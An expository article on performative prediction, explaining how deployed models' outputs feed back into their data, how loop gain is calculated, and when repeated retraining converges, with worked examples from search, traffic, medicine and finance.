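# Measuring How Strongly a Deployed Model's Outputs Feed Back into Its Environment

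## How a deployed model comes to shape its own data

A machine learning model finds patterns in past data and uses them to produce predictions, rankings or text. When people act on those outputs, they can change the data that determine the model's later outputs, which creates a feedback loop. Researchers call the outputs' influence on the data performativity. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) attributes performativity to every prediction that people react to, from election polls and credit scores to traffic estimates and AI assistants.

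*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a deliberately simplified case. A search engine's engineers want to identify "newsy" results, meaning those relevant to people who want to read the news. They use historical records to build a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. In those records, newsy results tend to have a high click-through rate, the share of people shown a result who click on it, so the classifier gives weight to clicks. The search engine then begins to feature results with high newsiness scores. Featured results attract more clicks because of their position, which raises their scores and leads the search engine to feature them still more prominently, even though the pages themselves have not changed.

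A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets them so that the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Each example usually pairs features, the facts the model takes as input, with a label, the answer it should give. In the search case, the click-through rate is a feature and "newsy" or "not newsy" is the label. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. Retraining means repeating the training on newer data and deploying the result.

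The data distribution describes how often each combination of features and labels occurs. Conventional machine learning theory treats it as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces this single distribution with a distribution map, a function that gives the data distribution each model would produce if deployed.

Every feedback loop has an outward link from the model's outputs to people or the environment, and a return link from the changed environment back to the model's inputs or training data. One pass through both links is a cycle. In the outward link of this example, the newsiness score changes the results page and therefore what people click. In the return link, the click records feed into the classifier. This loop doesn't require retraining. The model's parameters can stay fixed because the effect returns through its inputs.

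### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

The newsiness score is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes it look more correct. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Traffic forecasts often cause the opposite of what they predict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 software agents, all running on the same GPT language model, choose repeatedly between two identical roads. The journey took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly, and close to 100 on a road that carried nearly all of them. Before each choice, the agents were told which road had been less crowded the day before. When the message also warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road and might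 congest it, about 96% of the agents took the other one. Mean travel time was 95 minutes with the warning and 64 without it. Because the avoided road was again the less crowded one, the next day's message repeated the same warning. All ten simulated populations were still stuck in this pattern when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone.

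A real case, with a human forecast instead of a model's, occurred in Los Angeles in 2011. Officials and the media predicted gridlock for a weekend when a bridge project would close ten miles of the Interstate 405 freeway. Taylor and Wachs (2014), in *Carmageddon in Los Angeles*, compared traffic with ordinary weekends and found it well below normal, both on nearby roads and on distant parts of the freeway network. Most people had cancelled trips. Drivers began to return before the weekend was over as they learned that the roads were clear, and by the Sunday of a second closure in 2012, traffic was back to its usual level. The forecast was not the only reason traffic fell, since officials also pleaded with people to stay at home.

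At least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome lies within fixed bounds and responds continuously to the forecast, without jumps. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, made this argument in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had thought in 1928 that a public forecast must make itself wrong. Suppose that 80% of drivers take a road when the forecast puts nobody on it, that 20% take it when the forecast puts everybody on it, and that the response is linear in between. If *f* is the forecast share, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6*f*, so a forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%.

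That forecast can be hard to find in practice. Self-negating loops push back against disturbances, but delay can make them unstable. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) models drivers who choose between two roads using outdated travel times. Above a critical delay, the drivers overreact, and the swings between the roads grow until traffic jams throughout the system.

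### Three routes back to the model

A deployed model's outputs can change the inputs it later reads, change the outcomes used as labels, or become training data themselves.

The input route is the fastest because it can operate between one prediction and the next. Examples are the newsy classifier and a video service whose features include viewing time, which depends on what the service recommended earlier.

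The label route operates only when the model is retrained. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on past records gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Hospital policy reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. Other transplant patients also go without ECMO and die, and their deaths enter the records as outcomes. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. Better ECMO equipment might by then have saved some of them, but the data would not show this.

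In the third route, the output itself becomes a training example. A language model writes text, people publish it, and developers later collect it to train another model. This can happen even if no reader believes the text or acts on it. Hardt treats training on mixtures of real and model-generated data as another case of the same retraining problem.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide feedback loops more finely for systems that make decisions about people, according to which part of the system a decision alters.

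| Type of loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the model | Non-native speakers abandon a speech recogniser that serves them badly |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
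| ML model | The data for training or checking the model | A lender sees repayment records only for people who received loans |

Sampling, individual and feature loops can change a model's inputs, and also its training data if the organisation retrains it. Outcome loops change the labels, while ML model loops determine which labels anyone sees. Generated text fits the ML model type best, although in Pagan and colleagues' examples the model's decisions determine which records enter the data, whereas a language model's output itself becomes a record. Several loops can run at once, and lending can contain all five, so an engineer who measures only the effect on credit scores may miss that rejected groups have stopped applying.

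### Telling feedback from other changes

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and this is called external drift. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a model, with a triage system that changes the pattern of arrivals. In the search example, a week of dramatic events would raise clicks on news pages even without the classifier. Both kinds of change can happen at the same time, and Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart, because they detect that the data have changed but not why.

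A model can also affect people without creating a feedback loop. If a bank's high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, Pagan and colleagues count this as an outcome loop only if the bank uses the default again, for example as a label in retraining. Otherwise the effect is one-way. It may still be the most important thing about the model, but measuring feedback would not reveal it.

Ordinary model error is harder to separate from feedback, because feedback can look like error. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within the next six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall never comes. In the records the warning now looks like a false alarm, so the more successful the treatment, the less accurate the model appears. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling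 prophecies* examines the reverse case, in which a model's performance holds up after deployment while the decisions based on it harm patients. Accuracy figures alone therefore cannot show whether a feedback loop is present.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with a simple identity. Let φ stand for the model in service now and θ for a proposed replacement. Write *D*(φ) and *D*(θ) for the data that each would produce, and Risk(θ, *D*) for the average error of θ on data *D*. The error of θ after its own deployment is then

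Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on present data, which engineers can estimate before deploying it. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the model shifting the data. It can be negative, since a model may reduce its error by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Wager and colleagues apply a similar comparison to single predictions. They define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any predictions. Nobody can observe both, and the correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions doesn't help much, because a page that is newsy on Monday will usually be newsy on Tuesday regardless of what the model predicted.

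The standard remedy is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides which people, pages or hospitals receive a treatment. With enough of them, the groups resemble each other in all other respects, so a difference in results larger than chance would explain must come from the treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or care units to work with or without a model. Wager and colleagues instead add small random changes to live predictions and look for traces of them in later predictions. External drift affects both sides of such a comparison alike, so it largely cancels out.

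### Why strength matters more than existence

If nearly every prediction that people act on has some influence on later data, proving that a feedback loop exists is much less informative than measuring its strength. Loop gain measures this strength as the fraction of a small change in a model's output that returns as a change in its output one cycle later. A change that returns smaller each cycle fades away, while one that returns larger keeps growing until something stops it.

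Wager and colleagues' work with a real search-engine classifier shows why engineers need to know the size of feedback. They added artificial feedback to historical logs, using rules they thought realistic, and recovered its approximate shape. The average effect was well within the classifier's ordinary noise, and they judged that it might not be much of a concern yet, but warned that a seemingly harmless change elsewhere in the system could increase it later.

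The two-road game allows a sharper comparison because the message stayed the same while the audience changed. Six groups of 20 people received the tip and the warning and averaged about 62 minutes, close to the time for an even split. GPT groups of the same size averaged 96 minutes. The warning also lengthened journeys for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. The human and GPT groups played at different times and under different incentives, so the gap between them is a rough measure. Even so, asking only whether the warning could feed back on traffic would have missed most of the difference between these populations.

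Strength has to refer to the whole loop. A chat assistant may change the opinions of millions of people, but if nothing they later write or do reaches its inputs or training data, the gain is zero. The loop can also be weak when generated text makes up a large share of the training data, if that text barely changes what the next model produces. A strong loop can be benign. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and feedback from the group's clicks gradually corrected the error. In another, however, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and one group's share of users fell from half to about 9%.

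## What loop gain is and how to calculate it

Engineers can use loop gain to work out how far a disturbance will spread and how long it will last. Suppose a search engine redesigns its results page, and the redesign alone would raise a page's newsiness score by 2 points. Let *x*(*t*) be the rise in the score after *t* cycles, *u* the lasting push of 2 points, and *g* the loop gain. In the simplest case, each rise returns one cycle later multiplied by *g*, and the push adds to it:

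*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* · *x*(*t*) + *u*.

With a gain of 0.5, the score rises by 2 points, then stands at 3, 3.5 and 3.75 above its old level, and approaches 4. At the resting point, *x* no longer changes from one cycle to the next, so *x* = *gx* + *u*, which gives

*x* = *u*/(1 − *g*).

The factor 1/(1 − *g*) is called the multiplier, and it applies only when *g* lies between −1 and 1. At a gain of exactly 1, the score climbs by another 2 points every cycle without end. Above 1, the steps get larger each cycle. The formula still gives a number for gains above 1 (−4 for a gain of 1.5), but the score moves away from that point.

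A one-off disturbance shrinks to *g*ᵗ of its original size after *t* cycles. If *g* is between 0 and 1, the disturbance halves every ln 0.5/ln *g* cycles.

| Loop gain | Multiplier for a lasting push | Cycles for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |

A lasting push takes as many cycles to reach half its full effect as a one-time push takes to fade by half. A short test can therefore miss most of a strong loop's effect. If a cycle lasts a day, a two-week test captures 77% of the full effect at a gain of 0.9, but only 13% at 0.99.

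### Why precision matters near one

Suppose engineers measure a gain of 0.9, give or take 0.05. The loop could then multiply a push by anywhere from about 6.7, at a gain of 0.85, to 20, at a gain of 0.95. With the same error around a gain of 0.3, the multiplier would range only from 1.3 to 1.5.

Climate scientists know this problem well, because warming sets off changes that cause further warming. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) showed that the error in the multiplier is roughly the error in the feedback times the square of the multiplier, for small errors. At a multiplier of 3, the error grows about ninefold. The effect is also lopsided, so in the example above, overestimating the gain by 0.05 has very different consequences from underestimating it by 0.05.

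Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the underlying processes would do little to narrow the range of climate forecasts. Hannart et al. (2009) disagreed, using the same framework to show that narrowing the feedback estimates reduces the uncertainty almost in proportion. The arithmetic for a deployed model partly supports Hannart et al. Halving the error on a loop gain of 0.9, from ±0.05 to ±0.025, shrinks the range of multipliers from 6.7–20 to 8–13.3, so extra precision helps considerably when the loop gain is near one.

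### Gain as a product of links

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a loop in which both links are easy to see. A classifier estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, and one of its features is the expected cost of a click on an ad. Another team starts using the classifier's output to decide how many candidate ads to fetch. Queries with high scores get more candidate ads, competition in the ad auction pushes up the cost of a click, and the higher cost raises the classifier's estimate of commercial intent.

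If a 1-point rise in the score raises the click cost by 0.6 units, and each unit of click cost raises the next score by 0.5 points, the loop gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions with the same loop gain but different values for the individual links. Without correction, the feedback left an error that settled at a constant proportion of the quantity predicted.

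A loop with one strong link can still have a low gain. With an outward link of 0.9 and a return link of 0.1, the gain is only 0.09, even though the model affects its environment more than in the first example. The size of a single link also depends on the units. Measuring click costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies the outward link by 100 and divides the return link by 100, so their product, the gain, stays the same.

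When a model reads several features, each can create its own feedback loop. To calculate the total gain, Wager and colleagues multiply the model's weight on each feature by the prediction's effect on that feature, then add the results. Suppose click cost contributes 0.3 and a second feature contributes −0.2, for a total gain of 0.1. If an engineer removes the second feature because it seems unnecessary, the gain rises to 0.3.

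### Negative gain and delay

Self-negating loops have a negative gain. In the earlier road example, a forecast *f* produced an actual share of 0.8 − 0.6*f*. If the forecaster publishes each day's actual share as the next day's forecast, the gain is −0.6. A first forecast of 0% brings 80% of drivers onto the road, followed by 32%, 61% and 44% on the next three days, approaching 50%. The multiplier is 1/1.6, or about 0.63, so this loop reduces the effect of any lasting push.

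If drivers reacted twice as strongly around the halfway point, the gain would be −1.2. An error of 5 percentage points would become 6 points in the opposite direction, then 7.2 in the original direction, and the swings would grow until they reached some limit. A simple loop is therefore stable when its gain lies between −1 and 1.

Delay alone doesn't change that condition. A change that takes two cycles to return instead of one still fades, only more slowly. Delay becomes dangerous when a disturbance also persists until the correction arrives. Suppose each cycle's correction equals 80% of the disturbance as last observed. If observations are current, only 20% of the disturbance remains after one cycle. If they are one cycle old, the corrections overshoot but the swings die out, and if they are two cycles old, the swings grow.

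*Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that denser networks start to oscillate at shorter delays, and tested its predicted thresholds on an electronic circuit. The onset may be less abrupt in a varied population. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), equations predicted sudden instability at a critical delay, but in simulations the risk rose gradually. The simulated agents sometimes acted at random, could choose a moderate action, and occupied different positions in a network, which dispersed or weakened the swings.

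### When one loop has many gains

In the linear recursion, the gain is the same everywhere. Chamandy and colleagues consider a constant gain unlikely in practice and use the linear case because it is easy to analyse. When the response is curved, the local gain is its slope at the system's current state.

The S-shaped response *x*(*t* + 1) = tanh(1.5 · *x*(*t*)) is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. Near zero the local gain is 1.5, so a small positive disturbance grows. It stops growing at about 0.86, where the flattening, called saturation, has reduced the local gain to about 0.4. An engineer who measured the loop only at this point would find it stable and could miss that it had already run away.

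Thresholds create sharper differences in local gain. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. A slightly different prediction changes nothing for a patient far from that level, so the local gain there is zero, but it can decide whether a patient right beside the level is treated. The usual condition for repeated retraining to settle, εβ/γ < 1, uses the largest sensitivity anywhere on the distribution map, so a single jump violates it.

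Gain can also differ between groups. Wager and colleagues suggest estimating it separately by region, and they note that good search results may respond differently from terrible ones. Suppose 90% of pages have a gain of 0.3 and the other 10% have a gain of 1.2. The average gain is only 0.39, but disturbances in the smaller group still grow every cycle. If every page receives a 1-point disturbance, the average disturbance shrinks for three cycles, then grows, and exceeds its original size by the thirteenth cycle, when almost all of it is in the smaller group.

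### Coupled models

Two models that are stable separately can be unstable together. Suppose one model estimates commercial intent, another estimates click costs, and each affects the other's inputs. Each has a self-gain of 0.4, meaning that 40% of a change in its output returns to it one cycle later. Each also has a cross-gain of 0.7, the fraction of a change in its output that appears in the other model's output:

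*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.4*x*(*t*) + 0.7*y*(*t*)

*y*(*t* + 1) = 0.7*x*(*t*) + 0.4*y*(*t*).

If both outputs start 1 point too high, both are 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 points too high after one cycle, and the errors keep growing by 10% per cycle. If one starts 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low, each error shrinks to 0.3 points and changes sign. The factors 1.1 and −0.3 are the pair's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one cycle multiplies a pattern of errors without changing its proportions. A system is stable only if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, so this pair is unstable.

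Testing one model for a single cycle would measure only its self-gain of 0.4. A longer test would show that this figure understates the feedback. After two cycles, 65% of a disturbance remains, compared with 16% if the model were isolated, because most of what remains has travelled through the other model and back.

*Control-Oriented Learning for Dynamic Tracking and Stability Analysis of Soft Pneumatic Actuators* (2026) tests the eigenvalue rule on an air-driven robotic device. Researchers randomly varied the controller's settings, calculated the largest eigenvalue and then ran the controller on the hardware. Some settings whose largest eigenvalue was above one made the device diverge so quickly that the researchers had to stop it to prevent damage. The rule applies only near one operating point, so it doesn't guarantee stability further away.

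Adding more models can also destabilise a system. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several models that predict the same outcome while pushing it away from their predictions, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. If each model's influence is fixed, the models converge as long as they update slowly enough. But at any fixed update speed, some of these systems become chaotic once the models' combined influence is large enough.

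In a simplified linear version, suppose identical funds each move halfway towards the best fit to current data, and each fund's forecast pushes the outcome the other way with a strength of 0.5. With four funds, the shared gain is 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = −0.5, and errors fade. With eight, it is 1 − 0.5 × (1 + 4) = −1.5, and errors grow, although no individual fund has changed its method.

### Positive feedback and instability

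A loop with positive feedback, meaning a gain above zero, can still be stable, though people often assume otherwise. In a public-address system, sound from the loudspeakers reaches the microphone and comes out again louder. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback*, the system stays stable while the combined gain of the forward and feedback paths is below one.

Pagan and colleagues object more broadly, from systems theory, that the sign of feedback doesn't determine whether a loop is stable. Saturation can stabilise a positive loop, negative feedback can be unstable, and the sign can change with operating conditions. Their claim that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is too strong for the recursion used here. With a gain of 0.3, the feedback is linear and positive, yet disturbances fade.

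The guarantee does hold when a quantity persists on its own and feedback adds to it. Suppose a platform ranks accounts by their number of followers, existing followers stay, and every 100 extra followers attract 3 more each day through better placement. The extra followers multiply by 1.03 a day and double in about 23 days. If engineers ranked an account for one day as though it had 100 more followers, they would see 3 new ones the next day and might report a gain of 0.03, but those 3 would stay and attract others. Chamandy and colleagues exclude this kind of memory by assuming that earlier predictions have no further influence once the latest one is known.

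A stable loop can still have an undesirable result. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, recommendations shifted users' interest in an item towards whatever the platform showed them. Users with high initial interest became more interested, the others became less interested, and the population settled into a stable but polarised state.

### Quantities that resemble loop gain

Successive predictions are correlated even without feedback, so mistaking that correlation for gain can greatly exaggerate a loop's strength. Suppose a page that scores 1 point above average today would tend to score 0.85 points above average tomorrow without feedback, and feedback adds 0.10 points. A simple regression of tomorrow's score on today's gives a coefficient of 0.95. Treating this as the gain would imply a multiplier of 20, but the true gain of 0.10 gives a multiplier of about 1.1.

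External drift can produce an equally serious error. Financial market researchers use the Hawkes process, a model in which each event, such as a trade, can trigger others. Its branching ratio is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. As with loop gain, a ratio above one can lead to explosive growth. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) applied the standard estimation method to events that did not trigger each other but whose underlying rate sometimes changed. The method estimated a ratio close to one, although the true ratio was zero.

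Filimonov and Sornette used this result to dispute *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013), which had found market data consistent with a ratio of one. They had earlier estimated ratios of 0.7 to 0.8. The difference is large in practice, because the multiplier is between 3.3 and 5 for those ratios but grows without limit as the ratio approaches one. Estimates can also be too low, because records that begin too late omit some triggering events.

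Exposure ratios measure only part of the outward link. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compares how many people saw a set of tweets in a group with algorithmic ranking and in a control group. An amplification ratio of 50% means that a user in the first group was 50% more likely to encounter one of the tweets. The gain could still be zero if nothing those users did affected later rankings. The ratio can also include the effects of differences between feeds other than ranking. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares two feeds on X and notes that its version of the ratio captures the whole change in exposure from switching feeds, only part of which comes from ranking.

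## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining a model on recent records. If the model helped cause the change, its replacement will cause another, and they may have to retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this repeated retraining settles. Each cycle of the feedback loop now runs from one retraining to the next, and the question is whether successive models become more alike.

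In an idealised version of retraining, a developer deploys a model with parameters θ(*t*), collects unlimited data from *D*(θ(*t*)), the distribution this model produces, and then deploys whichever model has the lowest average loss on those data. The loss measures error, for example as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome.

### Stable and optimal models

Retraining stops changing the model once the model is performatively stable, meaning that it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. A stable model may not be performatively optimal. The optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), which is a model's average loss on the data produced by its own deployment.

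Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ*X*. The true probability is 0.5 + μ*X* + εθ*X*, so forecasting a higher chance of heads makes heads more likely. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, and consider tosses where *X* is +1. The stable model gives heads a 62.5% chance, which matches how often heads come up. The optimal model gives heads a 66.7% chance, but heads come up only 63.3% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.2333 instead of 0.2344, because its more extreme forecasts push the coin further from an even chance and make it easier to predict.

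Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether the new model performs better on that data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because developers would have to know how every other model would perform after its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

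### Why retraining can converge

The condition for convergence combines three numbers. The first is the sensitivity ε, the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Formally, every pair of models θ and θ′ must satisfy

*W*₁(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters, and *W*₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a heap of earth, *W*₁ would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For example, *W*₁ is 3 if a new model makes every journey 3 minutes longer, and 0.3 if it adds 3 minutes to only one journey in ten.

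The other two numbers describe the loss. Its gradient is its slope with respect to the parameters, and it determines which way training adjusts them. A loss is β-smooth in the data if moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. It is γ-strongly convex if it is shaped like a bowl whose gradient rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the bottom. The larger γ is, the less a given change in the gradient can move the bowl's lowest point.

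Now suppose two deployed models are a distance of 1 apart.

- The data they produce are at most ε apart.
- At the model that best fits the first data set, the gradient is zero. On the second data set, the gradient at that same model is at most εβ.
- The gradient rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the best fit to the second data set is at most εβ/γ away.

One retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below one, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. At a ratio of 0.5, seven retrainings remove at least 99% of the initial distance to the stable model, while at 0.9 it can take 44.

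The ratio is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some systems retraining converges no faster than this limit allows, so improving the guarantee requires further assumptions.

A stable model can exist even when retraining cannot reach it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists at any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within fixed bounds. Their proof doesn't show how to find that model, just as the 1954 argument that some public forecast will come true didn't show how to find the forecast.

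### A mean that responds to its own estimate

The simplest worked case comes from Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. A model estimates the mean of a quantity *z*, and publishing the estimate θ shifts that mean:

*z* = μ + εθ + noise.

With squared loss, the best estimate is the mean of the latest data, so each retraining gives

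θ(*t* + 1) = μ + εθ(*t*).

This is the linear recursion from the previous section, with a loop gain of ε and a lasting push of μ. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε), which is μ times the multiplier. For this loss, β and γ are equal, so εβ/γ is ε. The table shows what happens when μ and the first estimate are both 10.

| ε | First four estimates | Stable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10, 12, 12.4, 12.5 | 12.5 |
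| 0.6 | 10, 16, 19.6, 21.8 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | None |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.3 | −20, but retraining moves away from it |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also give a self-negating example, in which a forecast of a slow journey discourages drivers and so shortens the journey. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain alone would add 12, and each extra minute in the forecast removes half a minute from the actual time. A model trained before anyone sees its forecasts adds 12 minutes for rain. Successive retrainings change this to 6, 9 and 7.5 minutes, approaching 8. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 38 minutes, which matches the actual journey time.

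In both examples, the estimate changes only the mean of the data, and the stable model is also optimal. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that this no longer holds once the estimate also changes the spread of the data. Suppose μ is 5, ε is 0.5, and the standard deviation is 1 + 0.2θ, so higher estimates make outcomes more variable. Retraining settles at 10, with an average squared error of 9. An estimate of about 7.9 would be too low on average, but it would reduce the spread enough to lower the error to about 7.8. Retraining doesn't find this estimate because each round treats the current spread as fixed.

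### How far the condition applies to real systems

A ratio below one guarantees that retraining will settle, even for the worst system with the same ε, β and γ. A particular system may therefore settle when its ratio is well above one. Perdomo and colleagues built a simulator from the credit records of 18,357 people, in which borrowers adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds at small values of ε and failed to settle at large ones, but of the values they tested, only 0.01 gave a ratio below one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later set ε to 100 in the same simulator, about 10,000 times the limit, and still approached a stable model by collecting more and more data between deployments.

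The ratio also does not reflect the sign of the feedback. Loop gains of 1.5 and −1.5 both correspond to a ratio of at least 1.5, and full retraining diverges in both cases. If the developer moves only halfway from the old model to the newly trained one, the gains become 1.25 and −0.25, so the self-reinforcing loop still diverges but the self-negating one settles.

Developers rarely know the ratio for a real system. They choose the loss, so they can often calculate or bound β and γ. But ε depends on how people would react to every model the developer could deploy, including untried ones. Experiments on live predictions can estimate the reaction to small changes in the current model, but not the largest reaction across all those models. Like the size of any single link, ε also depends on the units, but the ratio does not.

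Other premises fail in common situations. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, and without a bowl-shaped loss, even very weak feedback can prevent retraining from settling. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is a straight line whose slope depends on the outcome. The best parameter is −1, the lowest allowed, when the outcome is positive, and +1, the highest allowed, when it is negative. If the outcome has the same sign as the deployed parameter, retraining alternates between −1 and +1 forever, however weakly the outcome responds to the parameter.

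Developers can raise γ with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable models. In the mean-estimation example with μ at 10 and ε at 1.5, a penalty that doubles γ reduces the ratio to 0.75, and retraining settles at 20. But publishing an estimate of 20 produces a true mean of 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40, so the estimate is half the correct value.

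Finite sensitivity fails wherever people act on a cut-off, as the doctors in the previous section do. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example with a single forecast between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and 1 if it is lower. No forecast matches its own outcome, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice", citing evidence from medicine, education and online search.

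The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory, so redeploying an old model brings back the old data. The follower-ranking platform described earlier breaks this assumption.

A more sophisticated procedure might find a stable model where plain retraining fails, but Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure is likely to work in general. Just above a ratio of one, finding a stable model to high precision becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. This holds even for squared loss and a linear response. Their result also describes the worst case among problems with many parameters. In the mean-estimation example, by contrast, a developer who knows that ε is 1.5 can find the stable value with one line of algebra.

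### Measuring sensitivity by predictions

People usually react to a model's predictions and never see its parameters, and two neural networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore define sensitivity as the change in the data per unit of change in the predictions. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. If the set of functions the model can represent is not convex, they guarantee convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

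The drawback is a stricter requirement on the data. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes with the χ² divergence, which compares how likely each value is under two distributions. It is infinite if one model produces values that can never occur under the other. Their test case meets the requirement because people may rewrite social media posts that a model rejects, but only into posts that were already possible.

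Khorsandi and colleagues improved the resulting condition to √ε·*M*/γ < 1, where ε is the new sensitivity and *M* is the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions. They also found that training on an equal mix of data from the last two deployments can raise the limit from 1 to about 1.155. This modest gain requires only that developers keep their old data.

### Mixtures of models

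Continuity is not needed if a developer keeps several models and chooses one at random for each deployment. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

Such a mixture exists even for the cut-off example. Suppose the developer uses forecasts of 0.5 and 0.499 equally often. The first produces an outcome of 0 and the second an outcome of 1, so the combined data are half zeros and half ones. The best single forecast for those data is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture's error is 0.2505, so the mixture is stable to within 0.0005.

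*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, gives a way to find these mixtures. An online algorithm updates its model after each round of data. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model, judged afterwards on the same data. If the regret after *T* rounds is *R*, choosing at random among the *T* deployed models gives a mixture that is stable to within *R*/*T*. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because regret compares the deployed models with the best alternative on the data they produced. The result holds for any distribution map.

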